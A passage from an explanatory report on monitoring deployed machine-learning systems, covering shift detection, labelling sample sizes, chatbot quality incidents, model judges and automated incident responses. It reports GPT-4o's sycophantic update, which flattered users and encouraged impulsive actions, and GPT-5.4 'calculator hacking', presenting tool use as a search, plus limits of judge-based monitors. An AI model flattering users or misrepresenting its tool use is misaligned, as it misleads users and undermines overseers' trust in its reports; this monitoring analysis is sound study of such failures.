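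Many of the methods raised alarms whether or not the shift did harm. On one income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 methods raised an alarm almost every time.

The team's method, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on labelled old cases. If it can easily do both, the new batch is probably unlike the old data. The better of its two versions detected at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful datasets and 71% on the seventh, heart disease. The choice of version mattered a lot, though, as one detected 19% of batches on the tissue images and the other 100%. Both versions also raised false alarms on more than 90% of batches in two of the harmless datasets, bank marketing and diabetes patients.

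The paper gives a reason why such mistakes are hard to avoid. Let $M$ be the set of inputs on which the model is wrong. If the rule connecting inputs and outcomes stays the same, the fall in accuracy is

$$Q(M)-P(M),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of old and new inputs. A shift does harm only if it moves cases into $M$. Without labels for the new cases, a monitor can measure how far the inputs have moved but has no reliable way to tell how many have moved into $M$.

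The main CALD results also used a training setting chosen with knowledge of the shifted data, although a fixed setting gave similar results on average. *When to Trust a PFN* states that the method is not meant to detect engineering errors or changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### When unlabelled data cannot reveal the decline

No label-free method can detect a change in outcomes if the inputs stay the same. Suppose a model predicts that patients with test pattern A will survive and patients with pattern B will die.

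| Month | Patients | Who dies | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 500 with A, 500 with B | Everyone with B | 100% |
| April | 500 with A, 500 with B | Everyone with A | 0% |

A label-free monitor uses only the inputs and the model's predictions, which depend on the inputs. Both are the same in March and April, so the chance of an alarm is also the same. If the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of normal months, it has a 5% chance of raising an alarm in April, even with larger batches or a better algorithm.

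More generally, the detection rate can't exceed the false alarm rate by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of unlabelled data in the two periods. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) similarly proves that, for models that rank company shares, no monitor built from predicted errors does better than chance if only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The distinction between a change in that relation and a change in the inputs is described there as an old one.

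Less extreme cases are realistic. A new treatment might save half the patients with a certain infection without changing their test results on arrival, so the model would overestimate their risk. In fraud detection, criminals may cause such a change on purpose. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes criminals who change their methods while keeping the overall pattern of transactions the same.

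Inputs and outcomes often change together, and a label-free monitor may then detect a decline. For example, a new disease can change both the mix of patients and what a fever indicates. But the monitor detects the change in the mix, so the size of its signal is a poor measure of how much the meaning of a fever has changed.

### How many cases to label

A small random sample of labelled cases removes this blind spot, because it measures accuracy directly. Suppose accuracy is normally 90% and a hospital wants to detect a fall to 85%. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it needs about

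$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.85\times0.15}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx250$$

labelled cases. It should raise the alarm if accuracy in the sample is below about 87%. The number is practically the same whether the hospital treats ten thousand patients or a million.

Smaller changes take many more cases to detect, about 5,700 for a one-point fall. Detecting the five-point fall with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm takes about 600 cases, which may be worthwhile if the hospital repeats the test every week. If the normal accuracy is also an estimate, from a sample of the same size, the hospital needs about 540 cases in each sample to detect the five-point fall.

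A decline in performance is harder to detect when the outcome is rare. About 4% of the GEMINI patients died within 14 days, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be 96% accurate. A more useful measure is the share of deaths that the model predicted. The hospital needs data on about 250 deaths, or roughly 6,300 patients, to detect a fall in that share from 90% to 85%. At the rates in the GEMINI data, the seven hospitals together would need between two and five months to treat that many patients.

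The sample of cases that doctors review has to be random. If they review only the cases that look strange, they will miss those where the model is wrong but nothing looks unusual. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) recommends active learning to reduce labelling costs. In active learning, software selects the cases most worth labelling, often those where the model is least confident. These cases are useful for retraining, but the hospital still needs some random ones to estimate accuracy and find mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

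Unlabelled cases can make an estimate from a small labelled sample more precise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels, then use the labelled cases to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose the guessed labels give the main model an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, the guesses give an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is 15%. The guesses understate the error rate by four points, so the corrected estimate is 16%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, although a bad one makes it noisier.

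The method was tested on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled cases did so at about step 800, so adding the unlabelled cases shortened the delay by about a fifth. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test, so detecting the decline depended on the labelled cases. The limit on false alarms was 25% for the whole period of monitoring, however long it lasted, which is much stricter than a limit of 10% for each batch.

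Unlabelled cases can help even when only the outcomes change, as long as some other cases are labelled. In simulations of this situation, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that adding unlabelled cases to a test on labelled data made it significantly more likely to detect the change.

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance hides a recent decline. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 20%, and the hospital tolerates an increase of five points. The average takes another 1,000 days to reach the 15% limit. A hospital that wants a quick warning should also calculate the error rate for recent weeks alone.

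## Chatbots: monitoring without a right answer to compare

A hospital knows within 14 days whether a patient survived. But when someone asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter, many different letters would work, and nothing that happens later shows what the right one would have been. Prediction bias therefore can't be calculated for the chatbot, because the formula subtracts an average outcome.

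A chatbot writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. These probabilities are numerical predictions, and during training engineers can check them against the next token in an existing text. In live use there is no such text. Labelling a random sample of answers, which would work for the hospital, helps less with a chatbot because two experts can disagree about which of two letters is better.

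Companies use several substitutes for a right answer. User ratings, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, are easy to collect, but they record whether people liked an answer, and people can like a wrong one. Complaints contain more detail and can reveal a fault that nobody had thought of, though a rise in complaints may only mean that the chatbot has more users. Engineers also run tests, usually called evaluations, that repeatedly put the same questions to the system and track its score, but these cover only the problems that engineers thought to include. A second model can also act as a judge, labelling each conversation according to written instructions. It can process far more conversations than people can read, but somebody has to check whether its labels are right.

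### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models; the models themselves had not changed.

| Fault | What it did | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September |
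| Wrong server setting | Gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | From 25 August; gone by 2 September |
| Compiler bug | Sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers unexpectedly sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. For customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud, it peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's cloud it stayed below 0.0004%.

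About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low misrouting rate can affect that many people. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted independently, someone who sent 50 messages would have a $1-0.992^{50}\approx33\%$ chance of being affected. But the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so the bad answers were concentrated in certain conversations. Users gave contradictory reports because some had a terrible session while others noticed nothing.

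The wrong server setting produced the strangest symptoms. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

Engineers exposed the compiler bug by fixing a different problem. In December 2024, they had noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. The cause was that some calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens as most likely. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

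### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. Anthropic says these did not help for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still get a test answer right. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not submitted as feedback.

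The small share of affected requests would have made the routing error hard to detect even with a good benchmark running on the live system. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of the questions correctly, and 70% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of questions go to those servers, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, engineers would need about

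$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times0.8\times0.2}{0.0008^2}\approx1.5\text{ million}$$

questions. In the worst hour, about 3,900 would have been enough. If engineers had tested the wrong servers by themselves, they would have needed only about 110.

However, they had no particular reason to try short requests on servers meant for long ones. A simpler check would have been to count the short requests reaching those servers, which should have been close to zero. Like comparing the orders that enter and leave Knight Capital's router, this requires no estimate of quality.

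User reports drove much of the investigation. They began in early August, when Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and by the end of the month they were frequent and persistent enough to prompt an inquiry. Engineers did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with a routine change made that day. Reports were more directly useful later, when the team had reversed the faulty code for Haiku 3.5 and saw complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug. Anthropic reversed the code for Opus 3 on 12 September and added the model that day to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

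Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and promised to run evaluations continuously on the live system. It added a test for unexpected characters before each release and began building tools for investigating feedback without exposing private conversations. It also replaced the approximate method for finding likely tokens with an exact one.

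### GPT-4o and the flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

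OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

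Ratings can favour flattery. Suppose 10% of conversations concern a plan with a serious flaw. In these conversations, the old model points out the flaw and gets 40% positive ratings, while the new model praises the plan and gets 80%. In all other conversations, both get 70%. The overall share of positive ratings rises from 67% to 71%, although the new model gives worse advice in every conversation about a seriously flawed plan.

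Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did a live comparison in which a small number of users tried the new version. That comparison relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Because OpenAI had partly trained the update on the same kind of signal, the agreement between the live comparison and the offline evaluations was weaker evidence than it seemed.

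Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It went ahead because the users in the trial seemed to like the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

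OpenAI withdrew the new version fairly quickly. Staff monitored feedback and early usage for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

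OpenAI then added sycophancy to its release evaluations. It also promised that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a release even if the evidence was only qualitative and the live comparison looked good. Other changes included more weight for hands-on testing, an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and announcements of even subtle updates. The rule about blocking a release seems the most important change, because it would let testers stop an update over a problem that, unlike sycophancy, no evaluation covers yet.

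### Which of the three signals would have helped

The table gives the nearest equivalents of the signals proposed in 2015. Most are checks the companies could have run, but neither reports having had them in place beforehand.

| Signal | Anthropic's faults | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction bias | Score on the live servers minus the score of a known working version | Rate of flattery forecast before release minus the rate in live use |
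| Action limit | Share of answers to English questions that contain Thai or Chinese characters | Share of answers that praise the user or the user's plan |
| Upstream producers | Share of short requests sent to the wrong servers | Whether the ratings that supplied the new reward favoured flattery |

Comparing scores is more useful for Anthropic's faults because the model was supposed to stay the same. If it answers worse on one kind of server, something is broken. An update is supposed to change the answers, so a difference doesn't show whether the update improved the model or damaged it. Even comparing the live rate of flattery with a forecast would have given no warning if the two had matched, since both could have been too high.

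Checking upstream data is also harder for GPT-4o. The ratings could have been complete, recent and correctly recorded, passing every check used in Google's pipelines, and still have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Someone has to choose which behaviours to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example, in which ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in its metaphors over several versions. No evaluation flagged the change. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few of these mentions asked for the investigation to include them. Mentions of "goblin" turned out to have risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

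Splitting the count by slice later pointed to the cause. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. An automated reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined, and the habit then spread to answers written without the personality. Software could compare the frequency of every word before and after each update, but it would also report many changes that nobody minds, much like the drift tests on hospital data.

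### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar run of problems in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three separate changes, this time in Claude Code and related products. The company's direct service for software developers was unaffected, so evaluations of the model servers alone could have looked normal throughout.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results with much shorter delays, and the company considered this a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. The tests had measured the effect of the change reasonably well, but not how much users would mind it.

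On 26 March, Anthropic made a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, so Claude continued working with less and less memory of why it was doing so. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug. Anthropic's staff missed it too, partly because two unrelated experiments made it difficult to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the bug after 15 days.

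The last change, on 16 April, instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. When engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction four days after its release. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the public version. It says the fixes were possible because users sent in reports or posted reproducible examples.

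InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. Like counting sepsis alerts, this method measures how often a system acts in a certain way without judging whether each action was right. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's findings, although the symptoms match closely.

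Complaints can also persist without an obvious cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex investigated reports of declining quality that its main product metrics did not show. Engineers added a way to trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. As a substitute for a label, they used hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product, and looked for hardware or software versions where it was lower. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so the team removed them. The team found no single large fault, but it did find a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected under 0.25% of sessions.

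At least one fault remained, which Fitch, a Codex user, traced to version 0.43.0, released on 1 October 2025, and reported the following January. The team had run evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards, including this one, but according to Fitch the problem appeared only in the public build and only on computers set up in certain ways.

### Can a model judge the answers?

OpenAI has tested model judges on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last answer and have an unreleased model write a new one. Judges based on GPT-5 check the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of answers with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same judges check real conversations with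 it. The researchers then compare the two rates, which is the closest equivalent of prediction bias for free text.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and live rates across three releases, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. But the simulation was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

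The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the live rate was 35.2. A gap that large would set off an alarm in a monitoring system, but an engineer would still have to find out whether the problem lay in the model or the forecast. Williams and colleagues checked by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

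None of these comparisons can establish that the judges are right, because the same judges produced both rates. If they miss half of all cases before and after release, the forecast still matches. Let $r$ be the true rate of misbehaviour, $s$ the share of real cases that a judge catches, and $f$ the share of innocent responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

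Suppose the true rate of misbehaviour is 10 per 100,000 responses, and the judge catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 acceptable responses. The measured rate is then about 19 per 100,000, and more than half of the flags are false. If the misbehaviour doubles, the measured rate rises to 28, an increase of 47%. When a behaviour is rare, false positives can therefore mask much of a real change, even with a very accurate judge.

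People can estimate how many flags are false by reading a sample of the flagged responses. Missed cases are much harder to find. If the judge misses one case per 100,000 responses, a person would have to read about 300,000 unflagged ones to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Engineers can plant known examples and count how many the judge catches, but these examples may be easier to recognise than real ones. Williams and colleagues describe their judges as "validated" but possibly imperfect.

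The results are also less informative about general quality than about misbehaviour. Written instructions can define lying about a tool more precisely than they can define a good cover letter, and a judge that detects such lies well may still miss a 3% decline in the quality of coding answers. A judge can also prefer the same kinds of answers as the model it is judging, or reward a quirk, as the automated scorer did with goblins. Because these judges label only one response at a time, they could miss a harm that builds up over weeks, which matters for sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on GPT-4o that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

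The judges rely partly on reading the model's reasoning, which may be harder to follow in future models. The simulations also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can run a rougher version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. In OpenAI's test, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 using WildChat, compared with 1.75 using the company's own recent data.

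Complaints can supply test cases that neither engineers nor judges would have thought of. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, OpenAI's safety report from October 2026, has a section on performance in cases flagged by users, alongside evaluations for hallucinations and deception. Such cases are chosen to be difficult, so a model's failure rate on them should not be used to estimate its failure rate in ordinary use.

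## How automated responses are designed

Monitoring shortens an incident only if a person or a program acts on what it detects. The table compares seven incidents from the earlier sections. People ended all seven, and several of the responses caused further harm.

| Incident | Signal that moved | Who or what noticed first | How long the harm lasted | What ended it | Did a response make it worse? |
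|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Unwanted share positions | Senior staff (97 earlier emails had no effect) | 45 minutes | Knight stopped the orders | Yes, staff removed the new code from seven working servers |
| Sepsis alerts at Michigan, 2020 | Number of alerts | Nurses | Up to four weeks | The hospital paused the alerts | Not as far as anyone reported |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattering answers | A few testers, then users | About four days | OpenAI returned to the previous version | No |
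| Three faults in Claude's servers, 2025 | Complaints | Users | More than five weeks | Engineers corrected the routing and reversed faulty code | An earlier fix had exposed one of the faults |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Error pages | An automated test | About three hours | Engineers restored an older file | Yes, staff switched off a working service in London |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Error pages | Automated alerts | 25 minutes | Engineers reversed a change | A kill switch had caused the outage |
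| Gmail, January 2026 | Failed spam checks | Automated monitoring | Nearly five hours | Engineers added capacity and switched off some functions | Yes, software kept retrying failed requests |

Software detected the problems first at Cloudflare and Gmail, where requests failed and a program could count the failures. When a system kept producing trades, alerts or answers as usual, people were the first to notice a problem. Those problems lasted days or weeks, except at Knight, where the losses were too large for the problem to continue that long.

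Both people and software made things worse, so neither is always the safe choice. The table probably understates how well automatic responses work, because companies publish accounts of long outages but rarely of faults that software contained within seconds.

Faster detection would have done little to shorten Cloudflare's November incident. An automated test detected the problem in three minutes, but engineers took another 126 to find the cause and 53 to repair it. According to Prince, they spent part of that time redirecting traffic and limiting accounts on a data storage service, because the first errors appeared there. A program that responds to symptoms would also act where errors appear instead of on their cause, and would do so sooner.

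### Matching the response to the fault

Alerting a person suits faults that do damage slowly or could have several causes. The person alerted needs authority to act and a procedure to follow. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team. The account that collected the unwanted positions also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

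Holding new data or a new model means keeping it out of use while the current version keeps running. This is usually the least harmful response, because the current model only gets a little older. Breck and colleagues recommend an automatic check that approves or rejects each new model before it handles live traffic. It should compare the model with its predecessor using a tight threshold, and with a fixed minimum score using a looser one.

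A fixed minimum accuracy catches small losses that add up across versions. Suppose a check allows accuracy to fall by up to one point between versions. A decline of half a point per version would pass every time and lower accuracy by ten points after 20 versions, which takes less than three days at seven updates a day, the average at Google. A minimum set five points below the starting accuracy would reject the eleventh version. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes pipelines that also block a model if software cannot verify which data and settings produced it.

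Throttling slows a system down without stopping it. It suits faults where the damage comes from the number of actions and a person needs time to investigate. The hypothetical bidding program in the section on Knight normally spends at most $18,000 an hour. If a fault would make it spend $1,000,000 an hour, capping it at $18,000 an hour reduces the cost of a 30-minute wait from $500,000 to $9,000. A false alarm would cost almost nothing, because the program rarely needs to spend more than the cap.

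Throttling also helps with retries. If software retries each failed request three times, a complete failure quadruples the number of requests just when the system is least able to handle them. After Cloudflare's November repair, a backlog of login attempts, together with retries, slowed its customer dashboard for about 50 minutes until engineers increased its capacity. Software that waits longer before each new attempt, and gives up after a few, puts less strain on a recovering system.

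A fallback is a simpler or older method that takes over when the main one is unsafe. Fallbacks suit faults in one part of the system, such as a missing feature. During the November outage, Cloudflare's email filter lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations. The filter detected spam less accurately but kept processing mail, and Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

Breck and colleagues advise teams to test a very simple model regularly, such as a linear model with few features, to see whether the complicated one is worth its cost. The simple model is also a good candidate for a fallback because it depends on few upstream data producers, though it will be of little use if the fault in the main model affects it too. Its owners should run it in the background on a sample of current cases, so that they know how well it works before they need it and can switch once the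 main model is doing worse.

Stopping suits systems where each further action adds damage and doing nothing is fairly safe. Knight's router was one, but the firm had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally. Stopping also makes sense for a system that controls access. While Cloudflare's login service was failing, people who tried to sign in got an error page, and none of them reached a protected application unchecked. Cloudflare's bot check, by contrast, now lets visitors through if it has no usable file. Turning away every customer usually costs a shop more than admitting some bots.

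Rolling back is appropriate when a fault began with a change to the model, its data or its code. Retraining is appropriate when the world has changed, provided the new labels are correct. Either response can make the problem worse if engineers misjudge the cause.

### Releasing a new model to a few users first

During a canary release, the new version handles a small share of live traffic and the old one handles the rest. Engineers increase the new version's share in steps as long as it does no worse than the old one. If it does worse, they or their software return its traffic to the old version. Running the versions side by side makes the comparison fair, because a holiday or a news story affects both.

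Breck and colleagues give an example of a fault that tests on old data would miss. Engineers rewrite one operation in the software that trains models, and a new model then depends on the rewritten version. The live servers still have the old version, so they cannot load the model. A canary release exposes the problem on a few servers, but finding it earlier, by loading the model into a copy of the live software, would be better. Many of the teams Breck and colleagues interviewed used canary releases, usually because their release software made it easy. One team without such software found its only attempt so painful that it said it would never try again.

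A crash shows up almost at once, but a small decline in quality can take a long time to measure. Suppose a new model lowers an advertiser's click rate from 2.0% to 1.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the new model must handle about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times0.02\times0.98}{0.001^2}\approx121{,}000$$

impressions. If the advertiser has a million impressions a day and the new model gets 1% of them, the test takes 12 days. The total exposure is still small, equal to about three hours of a full release.

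A system that updates its model seven times a day cannot wait 12 days to detect the decline. Only about 143,000 impressions pass between updates, too few to detect it reliably even if they are split equally between the old and new models. For such a system, a canary release mainly protects against crashes and large errors. Detecting slow declines requires a check against a fixed standard, such as a minimum accuracy or the gap between predicted and observed click rates.

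A canary release can also miss a fault in data that both versions use. If a spam filter's reputation list goes stale, the old and new filters both get worse, so comparing them reveals little or nothing. The same problem affects any comparison between two versions, however much traffic they get.

### When the old version no longer works

Rolling back is attractive because engineers can do it before they understand the fault. It fails when the world has changed since the old version was built. Suppose a spam filter's latest update contains a bug, so it catches only 85% of spam. The previous version caught 95%, but it catches only 20% of a new campaign that now makes up 30% of spam. After a rollback, the share caught would be

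$$0.7\times95\%+0.3\times20\%=72.5\%,$$

which is worse than the faulty update. Going back improves detection only while the campaign makes up less than about 13% of spam.

Teams can measure part of this risk in advance. Breck and colleagues suggest giving models of different ages a small share of live traffic and plotting their quality against their age. The curve shows how quickly an old model loses value, and therefore how long engineers can safely hold back an update. But it only describes ordinary ageing, and a sudden new campaign could make last week's model much worse than the curve predicts.

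An old version can also fail because the systems around it have changed. If a supplier has switched from seconds to milliseconds, a model trained on seconds will receive values a thousand times too large. If engineers have fitted a correction curve to the new model's scores, it may distort the old model's scores. Knight's rollback failed because customers' orders now carried the flag that activated the faulty old code.

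A rollback plan has to cover the model together with its features, settings and thresholds. Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise rollbacks when there is no emergency. Regular practice would reveal whether an old model no longer loads, or whether only one engineer knows the procedure.

Rolling back doesn't undo actions already taken. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to get rid of billions of dollars of unwanted positions. A spam filter's owners may likewise have to return thousands of legitimate messages to inboxes after fixing the filter.

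### How retraining can make a fault permanent

Automatic retraining keeps a model current, but it can also turn a temporary data fault into a lasting error. Suppose a fault in the reputation list makes a spam filter block all mail from a small bank. People rarely look in their spam folders, so they move only 5% of the bank's messages back to the inbox. The software records the other 95% as confirmed spam.

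In the new training data, 95% of the bank's messages are labeled "spam", so the retrained filter gives them a 95% probability of being spam. The filter blocks anything above 90%, so it blocks them all again, and the next set of labels looks the same. Repairing the reputation list no longer helps, because the error is now in the labels. If people had marked 15% of the messages as not spam, the estimate would have fallen to 85%, and the bank's mail would have started getting through.

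The usual check on a new model would not catch this, because the test data contain the same wrong labels. On mail from the bank, a filter that blocked everything would appear 95% accurate, and one that correctly delivered everything only 5%. Breck and colleagues warn that a bug in a feature may be "almost impossible to detect" once it enters the process that generates the data, especially if it affects both training and test data.

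When an alarm suggests a data fault, the control plane should stop retraining first. If it only rolled back the model, the model would learn the same error from the same labels at the next scheduled update. Engineers then have to find when the fault began, remove or correct the affected data, and train again. This requires a record of the code and data used to build each model. People can label a small random sample of blocked messages to check that the repaired filter classifies them correctly.

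### Why most alarms are false

Automatic responses are only as good as the alarms that trigger them. Suppose a company runs 500 checks a day, and each one is wrong 0.1% of the time. In a 30-day month it runs 15,000 checks and gets about 15 false alarms. If one real fault occurs each month and the checks catch it 90% of the time, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+15}\approx5.7\%,$$

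or about 6%. The checks are accurate, but real faults are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. If the company had a real fault every day, the same checks would produce 27 real alarms a month, and 64% of all alarms would be real.

An alarm can be reliable enough to send to an engineer but too unreliable to trigger an automatic shutdown. A person can handle 16 alarms a month, which take about eight hours at half an hour each. Stopping a shop's checkout 15 times a month for no reason would be much harder to justify.

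Repeating a check before raising an alarm removes nearly all false alarms caused by chance, but not those with a lasting cause. A holiday that makes the data look strange, for example, will still make them look strange a minute later. If half of the false alarms recur, and the repeat catches a real fault 90% of the time, the share of alarms that are real rises only from 6% to about 10%.

### When software should act without a person

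Software should respond without waiting for a person if the expected saving is greater than the expected cost of acting needlessly. Let $p$ be the chance that the alarm is real, $D$ the damage per minute, $T$ the number of minutes saved and $C$ the cost of a needless response. The condition is

$$p\,D\,T>(1-p)\,C.$$

If 6% of alarms are real, a fault costs $1,000 a minute, and an automatic response saves 30 minutes, then

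$$C<\frac{0.06}{0.94}\times1{,}000\times30\approx1{,}900.$$

A needless response must cost less than about $1,900. (With the unrounded 5.7%, the limit is $1,800.)

Suppose an online shop would lose $200 if it needlessly held back a new fraud model, $1,500 if it needlessly switched to a simpler one, and $20,000 if it needlessly closed its checkout. Software could take the first two actions by itself, but it should ask a person before closing the checkout. If the shop made its checks ten times less likely to be wrong, about 38% of alarms would be real, and the limit on what a mistaken automatic action may cost would rise to $18,000. That is still slightly too low to justify closing the checkout automatically.

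For Knight, the same rule clearly favours an automatic stop. The firm lost about $10 million a minute on average. If stopping the router automatically had saved 40 minutes, it would have been worth the risk even if only 6% of alarms were real and each needless stop cost up to $26 million. At Michigan, saving a few minutes would have achieved little, because the extra alerts did their harm over days. Switching them off by mistake could have left a patient with sepsis untreated, so the decision was better left to people.

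The rule assumes that the response ends the fault. If the response works only half the time, the limit in the first example falls from $1,900 to about $960. If the response could make a real fault worse, the rule needs another term for that damage. The chance that an alarm is real also differs between checks, so a company should estimate it separately for each one. For example, a failed login page is much stronger evidence of a fault than a slight change in customers' average age.

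### Language models as incident responders

An automated response is faster than a manual one and spares engineers from being woken at night. But a program with a fixed response can handle only faults that somebody has anticipated. Engineers have started to use language models for the slower work of finding the cause of a fault. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes a system at the software company Atlassian that combines several kinds of records to rank possible causes.

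Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example from the company's own software testing. An engineer learned at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. In the past, the engineer would have expected to spend an hour investigating and fixing the problem.

Alex Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, reported more mixed results from live incidents in March 2026. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie calls language models "superhuman" at gathering evidence, because they can search many logs and measurements at once without getting tired. But Palcuie does not trust them to manage an incident.

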